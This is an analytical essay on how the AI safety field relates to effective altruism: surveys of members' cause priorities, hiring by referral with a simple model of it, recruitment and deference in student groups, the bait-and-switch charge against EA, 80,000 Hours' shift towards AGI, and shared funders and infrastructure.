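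One reader questioned the quality of the alignment sample. This person had abandoned the survey partway through because of its length, and thought that busy people wouldn't answer questions from a little-known company, so the respondents were probably junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of them had funding, about 75% had worked in alignment for more than a year, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation. These figures are good evidence against inexperience, and 125 respondents is a large sample for a field in which 80,000 Hours had counted about 300 people two years earlier. But alignment researchers who read neither forum were unlikely to see the survey, and they are probably the least likely to be EAs.

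The findings may also have gone out of date quickly. In the comments, someone from MATS reported that its winter 2023–24 programme had 4.6 male applicants for each woman, and the next one had 2.6.

A longer dispute concerned how EAs rank AI risk against other causes. On average, AE Studio's respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they predicted that other EAs would put AI risk first. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the EA Survey, objected in the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways*. In its own data, AI risk and biosecurity were the highest priorities both for a group of more than 500 employees of EA organisations and for a group of more than 800 people working directly on a cause. AE Studio answered that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged too, and that it had asked how promising each cause was,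 while Rethink Priorities had asked how to divide resources. AE Studio later replaced a headline about EAs' "lukewarm views" on longtermism with one calling them "not collectively aligned".

Rethink Priorities has the better case. Its samples are larger, and a question about resources makes people choose between causes. AE Studio's list of donations also casts doubt on how engaged its respondents were. It donated on behalf of 164 people who took the EA survey, so about a third of the 250 either failed the five-hour test or didn't choose a charity. AE Studio says stricter filters leave its main results unchanged, but the filtered sample still leaves out EAs who work on technical alignment, who presumably think well of AI safety as a cause.

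Rethink Priorities also asked EAs whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Respondents formed two clusters, one agreeing and one disagreeing. A researcher who used longtermism as the test of "EA views" would therefore exclude many people who consider themselves EAs.

No later survey seems to have asked a broad sample of AI safety workers whether they belong to EA. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (2026) covers disputed questions in alignment, such as what advanced AI would mean for animals. David Moss of Rethink Priorities has said that the organization is studying whom recruiters attract when they talk about EA and when they talk about AI, which would help fill this gap. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek reviews about three years of writing on hiring and lists a reliable count of the field's full-time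 workers among the things that should be published.

### How referrals work

A referral is a recommendation or introduction that leads someone to a job, grant, programme or event. Some referrals carry much more weight than others. The 80,000 Hours job board, which had more than 300 AI safety roles in September 2025, helps people find openings without giving employers any information about them as candidates. A career adviser who writes to an employer about a candidate gives the employer a reason to look at that application first.

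One referral often leads to another. Suppose an adviser sends a newcomer to EA Global, an effective altruism conference, where she meets a researcher who later writes the reference that gets her a job. The conference helped her get the job, even though nobody asked whether she was an EA.

Employers encourage this kind of networking. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that these employers advised job-seekers to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. Barnes recommends EA Global for this. The employers also strongly recommended publishing one's work, which anyone can do without knowing people in the field.

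The best figures on trusted references come from MATS, whose applicants could name two referees each. For its summer 2026 programme, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation received a ranking from at least one mentor, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The figure was 4.4% for applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI.

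These differences partly reflect experience, since someone who can name a referee at an AI safety organisation has often worked with that person. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the final stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted who would be ranked. Using it to choose between one ranked and one unranked applicant would identify the ranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the people whom mentors ranked (140 of 189) had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

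Employers also look for shared values, which they usually call "mission alignment". MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) describes one way to measure them. Applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored from 0 to 100 how closely each ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS wanted to know whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons, but the score measures agreement at least as much as motive, because a person with excellent motives might still rank the risks differently.

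Selecting for agreement is riskier when people misjudge what their colleagues think, and AE Studio found that alignment researchers misjudge this. In 2024, most of them didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within five years. They wrongly thought most of their peers did. A manager who preferred candidates with typical views could have chosen people for a view that most researchers didn't hold.

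### The case for referrals and the case against

Referrals save time in hiring. Zurek has heard that many jobs for generalists, who run operations and programmes, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

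Trust matters too, because many teams have nobody free to supervise a beginner. MATS interviewed founders, team leads and hiring managers in 2026 and concluded that the field's rapid growth makes employers extremely selective. According to Zurek's account of these interviews, experienced researchers are so scarce that employers want people who can work independently from the start. Employers can learn whether a candidate can do so far more reliably from a former colleague than from a CV.

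But hiring from a small circle can cost an organisation more than it saves, especially for senior posts. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for decision-makers at EA's central organisations. On average, they thought their first choice for a junior job was worth about $89,000 more to their organisation than their second choice. For a senior job the difference was about $455,000, far more than it costs to read a few hundred more applications. These figures are only a rough guide to what a wider search would find, because some respondents found the questions hard to understand and the figures compare candidates from the same search.

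If those estimates are roughly right, employers should search most widely for senior staff, but Zurek describes something closer to the reverse. Young researchers come in through fellowships with open applications, while a generalist's most promising route to a job is a personal connection. Employers say that for senior operations posts, they must choose between juniors who share their goals and experienced people who don't.

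Zurek also wrote that there were "close to no pools" of people outside AI safety with experience of building a field, except organisers of EA groups. One commenter called this astounding. The environmental movement has built organisations for more than a century, and the labour, religious and civil rights movements have thousands of organisers, many of them on LinkedIn. Zurek, who had organised EA groups before spending four months in AI safety, had told an earlier critic that such people exist but are hard to find because their job titles rarely mention field-building. The commenter is more convincing, since an employer who searched hard could probably find experienced organisers in the labour movement.

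A grant-maker gave Zurek a better argument for hiring insiders, which is that feedback in policy work is so slow and unclear that someone may lobby for years and learn little about what reduces risk. On this view, a young person who shares the funder's aims and can learn is often the better choice. Zurek points out that the grant-maker had also started young.

Referrals also make mistakes more likely to repeat. Suppose two referees each misjudge one candidate in five. If they judge independently, both will be wrong about the same candidate only one time in 25. But if the second referee met the candidate through the first and adopts the first one's opinion, both will be wrong one time in five. An employer who sees two warm references may think the evidence is much stronger than it is. The same problem arises when people who learned about AI risk from the same few writers judge one another's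 research proposals.

### Does the pipeline favour researchers?

Chris Clay, who reviewed the careers of fellowship alumni, argued in 2025 that AI safety's training programmes select too heavily for research ability. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. So many management and advocacy jobs in the field go to people who were first chosen as researchers. Clay suggested that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would miss out on a fellowship, might be at the 99th percentile in government work. He had spent six months applying for fellowships without success.

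Clay compared two imaginary candidates for a management job. One had done MATS, worked as a researcher and become a research manager. The other had an MBA and had managed people at a technology company for years before discovering AI safety. Clay thought employers would see the first as more committed to the mission, even though MATS was just a normal step in that person's career.

An experienced hiring manager replied that they would also choose the first candidate, but for a different reason. A researcher can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical knowledge can't easily learn to set research priorities. The hiring manager had also hired several people who looked less committed to EA than either candidate, and doubted that anyone who cared about the mission would have trouble showing it. A former civil servant agreed that technical people can learn to lead more easily than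 leaders can learn mathematics. Clay said the hiring manager's reply had changed his mind.

These replies are persuasive about managers of technical research but much less so about lobbyists, press officers and heads of finance. The hiring manager also conceded that two or three of four people hired without obvious EA credentials might have been passed over if the person reading their applications hadn't understood what made them stand out. Outsiders risk being overlooked in this way even when nobody is screening for EA views.

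Clay's main evidence that non-research skills are more valuable is weaker than his account of the fellowships. He relied on the Meta Coordination Forum survey, in which leadership and strategy scored 6.8 out of 7 and media skills also scored well. But the question was about the whole EA movement, and the organisers had invited some of the 25 respondents for their work in communications and fundraising.

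There are more programmes now than when Clay wrote. Zurek counts 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, although some of that work is also research. Zurek received six months of full-time training and a mentor through the field-building track of the Astra Fellowship, and can't imagine an outsider entering field-building without something similar.

### The insularity criticism

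Transformer's article complains more broadly that AI safety researchers work, socialise and seek funding within a circle so small that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Its main example is METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models. METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder linked to EA. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought researchers handled such ties in good faith.

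Ties like these create conflicts of interest, but they don't show that anybody's research is wrong. Transformer's evidence on this point concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers. An AE Studio survey found that alignment researchers rated interpretability and model evaluations above other approaches. But researchers might agree because they copy one another or because the work looks promising, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work, so at least one large employer was able to change direction.

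Some academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" methods that already exist. This duplication wastes time, whatever one thinks of interpretability. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

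Many insiders accept the criticism. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the written comments in its alignment survey, and one theme was that the community is small, insular and too easily led by a few prominent thinkers.

EA is only partly to blame for the field's closed circle. Transformer also describes researchers who live together in Berkeley, used to work together at OpenAI, or post on an invitation-only forum linked to LessWrong, where working on alignment professionally doesn't guarantee membership. Those ties would survive if every EA group closed. The article also says that academics form cliques and marry one another, and that university students are now very interested in AI safety. The students' interest should make it easier for employers to find people outside the circle, if they advertise.

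### A simple model of hiring by referral

A model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much referrals could affect the EA share of the field. Let *s* be the share of AI safety workers who are EAs, and *r* the share of new hires that come through referrals. Suppose that 80% of the people EAs refer are EAs, compared with 20% of those referred by anyone else or hired through open applications.

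If everyone makes referrals at the same rate, a fraction *s* of them come from EAs. The EA share of referred hires is then 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which equals 0.2 + 0.6*s*. Including open hires gives:

EA share of new hires = *r*(0.2 + 0.6*s*) + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.2 + 0.6*rs*

The field's EA share stops changing when it equals the EA share of new hires, which happens at *s* = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6*r*). The table starts with a field that is half EA and assumes nobody leaves.

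| Share of hires by referral (*r*) | EA share of the first new hires | EA share of the field after tenfold growth | Long-run EA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 36% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 46% | 43% |

On these assumptions, the EA share falls even when nine in ten hires come through referrals, but it settles at more than twice the EA share of open hires. Employers who rely most on referrals could change the result most easily, because cutting *r* from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the long-run share by about 12 percentage points, slightly more than cutting it from 0.6 to zero.

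The results depend heavily on who refers whom. If EAs were 31% of the field but held enough senior posts to make half of all referrals, then at *r* = 0.6 they would be 38% of new hires, so their share of the field would rise. If only 10% of the people non-EAs referred were EAs, the long-run share at *r* = 0.6 would be 24%.

The model also leaves out people who quit, who join EA after starting work in AI safety, or who stop calling themselves EAs. It holds the EA share of open hires at 20%, though that share has probably been falling as more people discover AI safety outside EA. It treats all hires as equally good, so it can't show whether a field with fewer EAs would do better work.

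Nobody seems to have measured *r* for the whole field. In the MATS figures, 26% of the applicants whom mentors ranked had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but MATS is a training programme with open applications, and some of those referees were surely not EAs. Employers could measure it by recording how each new hire first came to their attention and, if the hire is willing to say, whether they belong to EA.

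## How people and organisations are redirected from other causes to AI

Some people who now work on AI safety joined EA to give to malaria charities or campaign against factory farming, then applied for AI fellowships a few years later. Redirection is the shift of a person, an organisation or a budget from one cause area to another. EA's critics say its leaders planned these shifts, while its defenders say people heard a good argument and changed their minds.

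### Four processes that look alike

Both sides agree that EA's members care more about AI than they used to. The obvious explanation is that they were persuaded. For example, a donor might read about AI risk, compare it with malaria and move her money to AI safety.

An EA group can become more concerned about AI on average without any member changing their mind. This happens if the group starts advertising in the computer science department and its new recruits care more about AI than existing members do. It also happens if members who care about global health tire of hearing about AI and leave.

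The remaining possibility is deference, which means adopting the priorities of another person or organisation instead of working out one's own. A student might put AI first because 80,000 Hours or a funder does.

A yearly opinion survey could look the same under persuasion, deference, recruitment or departures, but the consequences differ. Persuasion and deference move supporters to AI from other causes. Recruitment adds supporters without taking any from other causes. Departures add no supporters and leave EA with fewer members. Deference also weakens the evidence that AI deserves its place among EA's priorities. Agreement among a thousand people is stronger evidence if each has studied the question than if they all copied 80,000 Hours, in which case it adds nothing to 80,000 Hours' own opinion.

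### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities' EA Survey has tracked the movement's priorities since 2015. In 2024, about 1,850 respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. AI risk and global health tied for the highest average rating. Ballan summarises the results in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and this table shows some of them.

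| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to divide EA's resources among broad groups of causes. On average they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to helping people in the near term and 24.3% to helping animals in the near term. The average respondent therefore wanted most of EA's resources to go to causes other than AI. Even the 35.0% overstates support for AI, because longtermist causes also include other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A supplementary survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24 listed AI separately. On average, respondents gave 23.2% to AI and 29.7% to global health.

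The answers varied most with how engaged people felt in EA. Respondents who called their engagement high or considerable gave longtermist causes 38.9% of resources, while the others gave 29.7%. The difference was larger for near-term work on human problems, to which the more engaged group gave 29.6% and the others gave 45.8%. Answers varied much less with age, sex and ethnicity.

Global health was far ahead in the first survey, in 2015. Ratings of most causes then rose until 2020. Since 2022 only AI risk and animal welfare have gained, and climate change and mental health have fallen to their lowest ratings so far. The rise of animal welfare is evidence against the view that EA steers all its members to AI.

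Between 2022 and 2024, respondents' agreement with longtermism fell slightly while their ratings of AI risk rose, so the spread of longtermism doesn't explain AI's recent gains as a cause area either. Some respondents have presumably come to see AI as a danger to people alive today.

The supplementary survey asked people whether they would have become involved in EA if it had not been doing much about the causes that interested them most at the time. A majority (57.2%) thought they at least probably would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have. Most also said that EA's ideas had mattered more to them than its causes.

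EA would not necessarily lose 31.5% of its recruits if it dropped everything except AI. Some of that 31.5% came for AI and would still have joined. But the loss could also be larger, because the survey missed people who came for global health, found mostly AI researchers and left before they could be surveyed. People are also poor judges of what they would have done years ago. Still, the answers suggest that the mix of causes affects who joins, though it wasn't decisive for most members.

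### Why the engagement gap does not prove persuasion

The difference between highly engaged respondents and the rest could arise because people who favour other causes are more likely to leave EA, although it looks as if people come to care more about AI the longer they stay. Suppose that 100 newcomers join and 40 of them favour AI. Half of these 40 stay and become highly engaged, but only a quarter of the other 60 do. That leaves 35 people, of whom 20 favour AI, so AI's share rises from 40% to 57% without anyone changing their mind.

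The other three processes can also raise the share to 57%, as these invented examples show.

| Process | What happens to 100 people, 40 of whom favour AI | Share favouring AI afterwards | People who changed priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 17 of the other 60 decide that AI matters most | 57 of 100 | 17 |
| Recruitment | 75 more people join, 60 of whom favour AI | 100 of 175 | 0 |
| Departures | 20 who favour AI and 45 others leave | 20 of 35 | 0 |
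| Deference | 17 of the other 60 adopt a leader's ranking | 57 of 100 | 17 |

In the example with departures, AI looks more popular than before even though the group has lost half the people who favoured it.

The surveys suggest that the growing proportion of highly engaged respondents does not fully explain the shift towards AI. That proportion rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. If the preferences of highly engaged and less engaged respondents had stayed as they were in 2024, this change would have raised the average allocation to longtermist causes by only about one percentage point (11% of the 9.2-point gap between the groups). Ratings of AI risk also rose within both groups over those years.

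New recruits don't seem to have very different priorities either. In the 2024 data, Rethink Priorities found no substantial relationship between the year people joined EA and how they divided resources, after controlling for engagement and a few other characteristics. This would be surprising if AI had gained support mainly because newcomers preferred it, unless older members had come to favour it about as much.

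Departures are harder to assess. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024. Some of those missing may have left EA, and others may have chosen not to take the survey again. Nobody can tell from the totals which causes they preferred.

Respondents in both years tended to agree that they had learned a lot from EAs with different priorities. This fits the idea that people in EA influence one another, but someone who learns a lot from an AI researcher may still give to malaria charities.

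One reader of the 2022 results argued that EA counts people as engaged when they work for an EA organisation, but not when they have an ordinary job and donate part of their salary, which makes supporters of global health look less committed than they are. Rethink Priorities replied that it had found the same pattern with other measures of engagement. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which began as a promise to help the global poor, leaned towards longtermist causes more than those who hadn't. This answers the objection about the measure well, but it doesn't show whether EA changed these people's views or kept the people who already agreed.

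Persuasion probably accounts for much of the rise since 2015, given that less engaged respondents have also moved towards AI. Departures could still explain a good part of the gap between less engaged and highly engaged respondents. Separating the two effects would require surveying the same people every year, including those who had left.

### Deference at Columbia

The EA Survey includes a question on whether EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. In 2022, 46% of respondents disagreed and 23% agreed. Those who rated AI risk highly in the 2024 survey were more likely to disagree. This is weak evidence about deference within EA, because people can distrust outside experts and still copy the leaders of their own movement.

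A former president of Columbia University's EA group described in detail how they had come to prioritise AI, in a 2023 account written after they resigned and left the community. The president had taken the group's introductory course as a first-year student, and three months later went to San Francisco for an EA Global conference and then a retreat for people building longtermist groups. Almost everyone at the retreat talked about AI safety as the most important cause. The president knew too little to argue, had no time to read up on the subject, and went home a self-described longtermist who put AI first.

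Other members approved. According to the president, people in EA have to justify their priorities only if they don't put AI first. The president concluded that the conversion had been a mistake only after several months and some published criticisms of EA.

By then the president was running the group. At the end of one introductory course, two of the five participants named global health as the most pressing problem, two named AI safety and one named climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in the subject. The president urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. An organiser who does this every term will end up with a highly engaged group that favours AI, even if the course persuades nobody.

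The account is weaker evidence that retreats convert people. The president later ran a retreat for newcomers from four universities, secretly hoping to win them over, and felt like a failure when none of them took EA seriously afterwards. The president also suspected that the account exaggerated group leaders' influence, since people who become highly engaged often already held similar views. The account comes from one person, who knew one group well and a few others through conversations with their organisers.

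Several people replied that they had seen similar things. One had felt social pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI. This commenter thought local groups made the problem worse because organisers can easily count new AI safety researchers but can't count people who have thought carefully. The commenter also said that senior researchers were much less certain than newcomers assumed, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were rather sceptical that AI threatened humanity's existence.

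Another commenter had worked on the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops, which deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ideas. The staff taught ways of thinking and, in the commenter's experience, never discussed applying them to AI safety. The commenter was dismayed that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a conclusion, and became much less supportive of recruitment at universities.

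Organisers may also have practical reasons to look for people interested in AI. Malaria charities mainly need money, and they can buy nets with it without a community of committed supporters. AI safety needs people who will work out for themselves what to do. One commenter pointed out that student groups can supply such people more easily than money. Another replied that students could be encouraged to take well-paid jobs and donate. A third warned that a group might fill up with AI supporters because they were useful to recruit, whether or not AI was the right priority. Newcomers could then mistake the number of AI supporters for evidence that it was.

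Some deference is unavoidable, because few first-year students can judge either forecasts about AI or trials of deworming pills. As a remedy, the president suggested that groups run writing programmes in which members work through their priorities for themselves. This would at least show members how much of their reasoning they had taken from others.

### The bait-and-switch charge

Some critics think EA's leaders steer people deliberately. They accuse EA of a "bait and switch" in which it recruits people through global health and then moves them to AI.

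Gleiberman makes the more careful version of this charge, arguing that EA uses the same phrases to mean different things to different audiences. When EAs address the public, impartiality means caring about people however far away they live, but among committed members it means caring about people however far in the future they live. "Doing good" likewise changes from helping the poor to reducing existential risk. Someone who has accepted the public meaning is already partway to accepting the other. Gleiberman links this to a "funnel model" that CEA published in 2018, in which people pass from a large audience through several stages to a small core.

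Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, contending that EA's founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Weiss-Blatt quotes old forum posts in support. In one from 2011, a high-school student remarked that the project that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". Someone Weiss-Blatt describes as an influential figure at Giving What We Can replied that this was right in public, while "hardcore members" heard about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered only insofar as it eventually brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

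These quotations are damaging because they show that several influential people wanted EA to present the public with priorities that differed from their own. Some who shared the priorities these people held were uncomfortable with this. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to discover that the core of the movement cared most about the far future, but uneasy that the introductory material gave a different impression. He compared the arrangement, "with some exaggeration", to a conspiracy or a church.

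The evidence for a plan by the founders is much weaker. Yudkowsky and Alexander didn't found EA's main organisations, and people argued openly about their advice. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, wrote in 2016 that he wasn't sure he agreed with that advice. Donations for malaria nets did pay for malaria nets, so global health was not the "mirage" that Weiss-Blatt calls it. By one estimate, global health received a larger share of EA's money in 2019 than respondents to the supplementary survey later wanted it to have.

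The charge is more convincing when it concerns careers. Donors can check what a charity does, but people who ask for career advice depend on the adviser to be open about which careers the adviser hopes they will choose. If they follow the advice, they may spend years retraining. Sam Hilton, who had organised EA groups, wrote in 2020 that his 80,000 Hours adviser seemed to have "a hidden agenda" to push him towards AI.

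People inside EA have tried to fix the problem. In 2019 EA Hub, a website for group organisers, recommended mentioning a wide range of causes, and warned that newcomers might feel misled if they heard only about popular ones. 80,000 Hours had long published its ranking of problems, but readers could miss it. After criticism on the EA Forum, the organisation stated its priorities on its front page and in the introduction to its career guide.

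*Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?*, a post on the same forum, proposes telling people on introductory courses how EA divides its funding. It argues that newcomers expect a balance among causes and then find that most funding and opportunities are for longtermist work. The claim about funding is doubtful, since global health received the largest share of EA spending for many years. But a student looking for a fellowship may well find few outside AI. Organisers could easily give newcomers figures for both spending and opportunities.

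### 80,000 Hours and AGI

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours made its preference for AI explicit by announcing that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. Its main reason, given on the EA Forum, was that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people had limited time to influence AGI before governments and others settled on laws and norms. And it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

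The announcement changed the organisation's work more than its opinions. Many of the staff already thought AI was the most important problem, and the career advisers already prioritised people who wanted to work on it. The podcast had to change more because it had covered a variety of subjects.

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* says the organisation would keep its existing articles and podcasts on other causes online, though perhaps less prominently. Its job board would still list jobs in other causes but be choosier about them. Adding these jobs takes little time away from finding AI jobs, whereas a writer who spends a week on a global health article can't spend that week writing about AI. 80,000 Hours therefore planned to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI. It would also do less to build the EA community and would hardly investigate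 careers in other causes.

80,000 Hours staff would ask how much a piece of work helped AI go better, whether or not the job had "AI" in its title. Preventing engineered pandemics could therefore qualify if AI made such pandemics more likely. For people with other interests, the organisation mentioned two other career services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

Many EA Forum readers were unhappy. One feared "losing one of the EA community's most trusted entry points" and wanted the AI work to take a new name, while at least a small version of the old service kept the existing one. This reader argued that newer organisations could not quickly replace thirteen years of experience, a trusted brand and a website that ranked well in searches. Another forum user had moved from clinical medicine to preventing pandemics after browsing the list of problems on the 80,000 Hours website. They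 thought they would probably not have joined EA if the site had offered only AI, and wished 80,000 Hours had given other career services time to prepare.

A reader who worked on AI full-time was also disappointed. This reader thought the case for ranking existential risk above every other problem depended on disputed views about the far future, so a central EA organisation should not base all its work on it. The reader also cited the finding that about 30% of EAs would not have joined without their preferred cause, but that figure overstates what EA stood to lose from the shift. The survey question was about the whole movement neglecting a cause, whereas someone who cares about global health can still find EA through GiveWell, Giving What We Can or a friend.

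In the comments, the head of the 80,000 Hours website accepted that the audience might shrink. She thought the shift could still do more good overall, because some careers have far more impact than others, and hoped that a more urgent message would attract older people. A colleague said they had considered a separate AI website and might still create one, but the existing site didn't reflect how urgent they thought the problem was. Chana Messinger, who had recently moved to 80,000 Hours from CEA, supported the shift but wrote that it "could definitely be a mistake", because it might put off part of the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of the risk or damage the EA community in the long run.

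CEA's chief of staff replied that CEA would continue to promote EA's principles rather than a single cause, and saw opportunities to fill some of the gaps. People interested in other causes could then still enter EA through CEA, but they wouldn't get the detailed career research that 80,000 Hours was giving up.

Another commenter welcomed the announcement for its honesty. This person thought the most influential people in EA had always focused on AI, and that young people could make better decisions once 80,000 Hours said so plainly. This openness is an advantage and answers much of the bait-and-switch charge. But it also makes the loss of an entry point more likely, because people told at the start that a website is about AI may leave before they read about anything else.

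80,000 Hours has grown since then. It had about 37 staff and contractors in 2024, and its *Half-year update* for late 2025 lists 50 staff. The same update announced a new edition of the career guide for May 2026, with two extra chapters on AI. 80,000 Hours has also begun offering advice calls to people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. It spends less time looking for jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and expects to miss some at less established organisations.

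Nobody seems to have measured how many people interested in causes other than AI have stopped visiting the 80,000 Hours website. Visits fell in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours attributes this mainly to a cut in marketing. The 2024 EA Survey took place too early to detect any such change.

One of the original reasons for the shift has weakened slightly. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" on its page with "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it thought neither period was more than 50% likely. That is still soon enough to justify urgency. But a few extra years make an entry point that covers many causes more valuable to AI safety itself, because someone who arrives through an interest in malaria has more time to change direction and retrain.

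In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) still focused on AI and called itself "cause-neutral", because it would change course if it came to think another problem was more pressing. A newcomer could easily think this means it gives every cause equal attention. It also considered itself part of EA's "ecosystem", while aiming at a much wider audience. Its website menu still lists factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems", and has a link labelled "Why focus on AI".

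## Shared money, offices, events and forums

80,000 Hours could make AI its main subject and still consider itself part of EA because the two communities rely on many of the same funders, offices, events, forums and support organisations. Some of this shared infrastructure is easy to divide, since an EA group and an AI safety group can each book their own room. Money is much harder to divide, because one grant-maker with roots in EA accounts for more than half of what AI safety's main funders expect to give in 2026.

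### Offices, conferences and forums

The communities now share few offices. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provide desks for people who work on AI safety, whatever they think of EA. Both could stay open if every EA organisation closed, as long as their donors kept paying the rent. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) names both among the organisations that were already coordinating parts of the field's training. The two communities were physically closer a few years ago, when CEA worked in the same building, Trajan House in Oxford, as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

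Organisations in the two communities also used to share a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations and employs staff for projects with no legal status of their own. The umbrella charity that EA's founders named in 2011 grew into this role and was later called Effective Ventures. It housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can alongside GovAI, the research centre for AI governance. This arrangement saved new projects a lot of paperwork, but it also meant they shared legal trouble. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures returned about $27 million to FTX's estate and began turning its projects into separate organisations. A project that leaves a sponsor needs a new board, bank account and payroll, which take months to set up but rarely cause the project to close.

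Conferences would be harder to replace. CEA runs EA Global, and AI safety employers recruit there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. If AI safety people stopped coming, their employers could easily pay for another event. EA Global would lose many of its attendees, and people who work on malaria or chicken welfare would have fewer people to meet and might have no conference in their city.

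CEA also runs the EA Forum, while LessWrong belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit led by Oliver Habryka. People in AI safety use the EA Forum for posts that concern only their field, including notices about AI safety grants. They could move these posts to LessWrong within a week. The EA Forum would then lose many of its writers, and EAs who doubt that AI deserves so much money would lose their easiest place to say so to the people who spend it.

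### How student groups came to have separate supporters

The communities have already divided their support for student groups. In 2023, CEA still helped both EA and AI safety groups. Its groups team found experienced mentors for AI safety organisers and invited these organisers to retreats with EA organisers, because no other organisation specialised in supporting AI safety groups. CEA then created a job for someone to build a project solely for AI safety groups and make it independent within about six months.

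Covarrubias wrote the plan for this project in December 2023. He thought it needed its own name and public identity to reach organisers outside EA. AI safety groups also needed things that EA groups didn't, such as technical training and advice that kept up with a fast-changing field. Covarrubias later co-founded Kairos, which now supports these groups.

Open Philanthropy took over the funding of EA student groups from CEA in 2022, and it also funded AI safety groups. It handed the EA groups back to CEA at the end of 2024. In 2025 it closed its programme and transferred most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It wanted to move its small grants elsewhere where possible, but had not previously seen a clear candidate to take on these groups. Its opinion of the groups' value had not changed, but it thought organisers benefited from more active support than it had given them.

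Administrative convenience therefore did more to separate EA and AI safety groups than any argument about whether AI safety belongs in EA. The separation is also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy has funded CEA for many years. In 2024, Open Philanthropy decided to stop paying undergraduates for part-time organising in both EA and AI safety groups. It thought student organisers already had enough unusual ideas to explain and shouldn't also have to defend their pay. Some readers objected that students without family money could no longer afford to do the work.

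### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

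The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, compares Coefficient with other funders. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information, and this table leaves out some smaller funders.

| Funder | Description | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400M | $1B |
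| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
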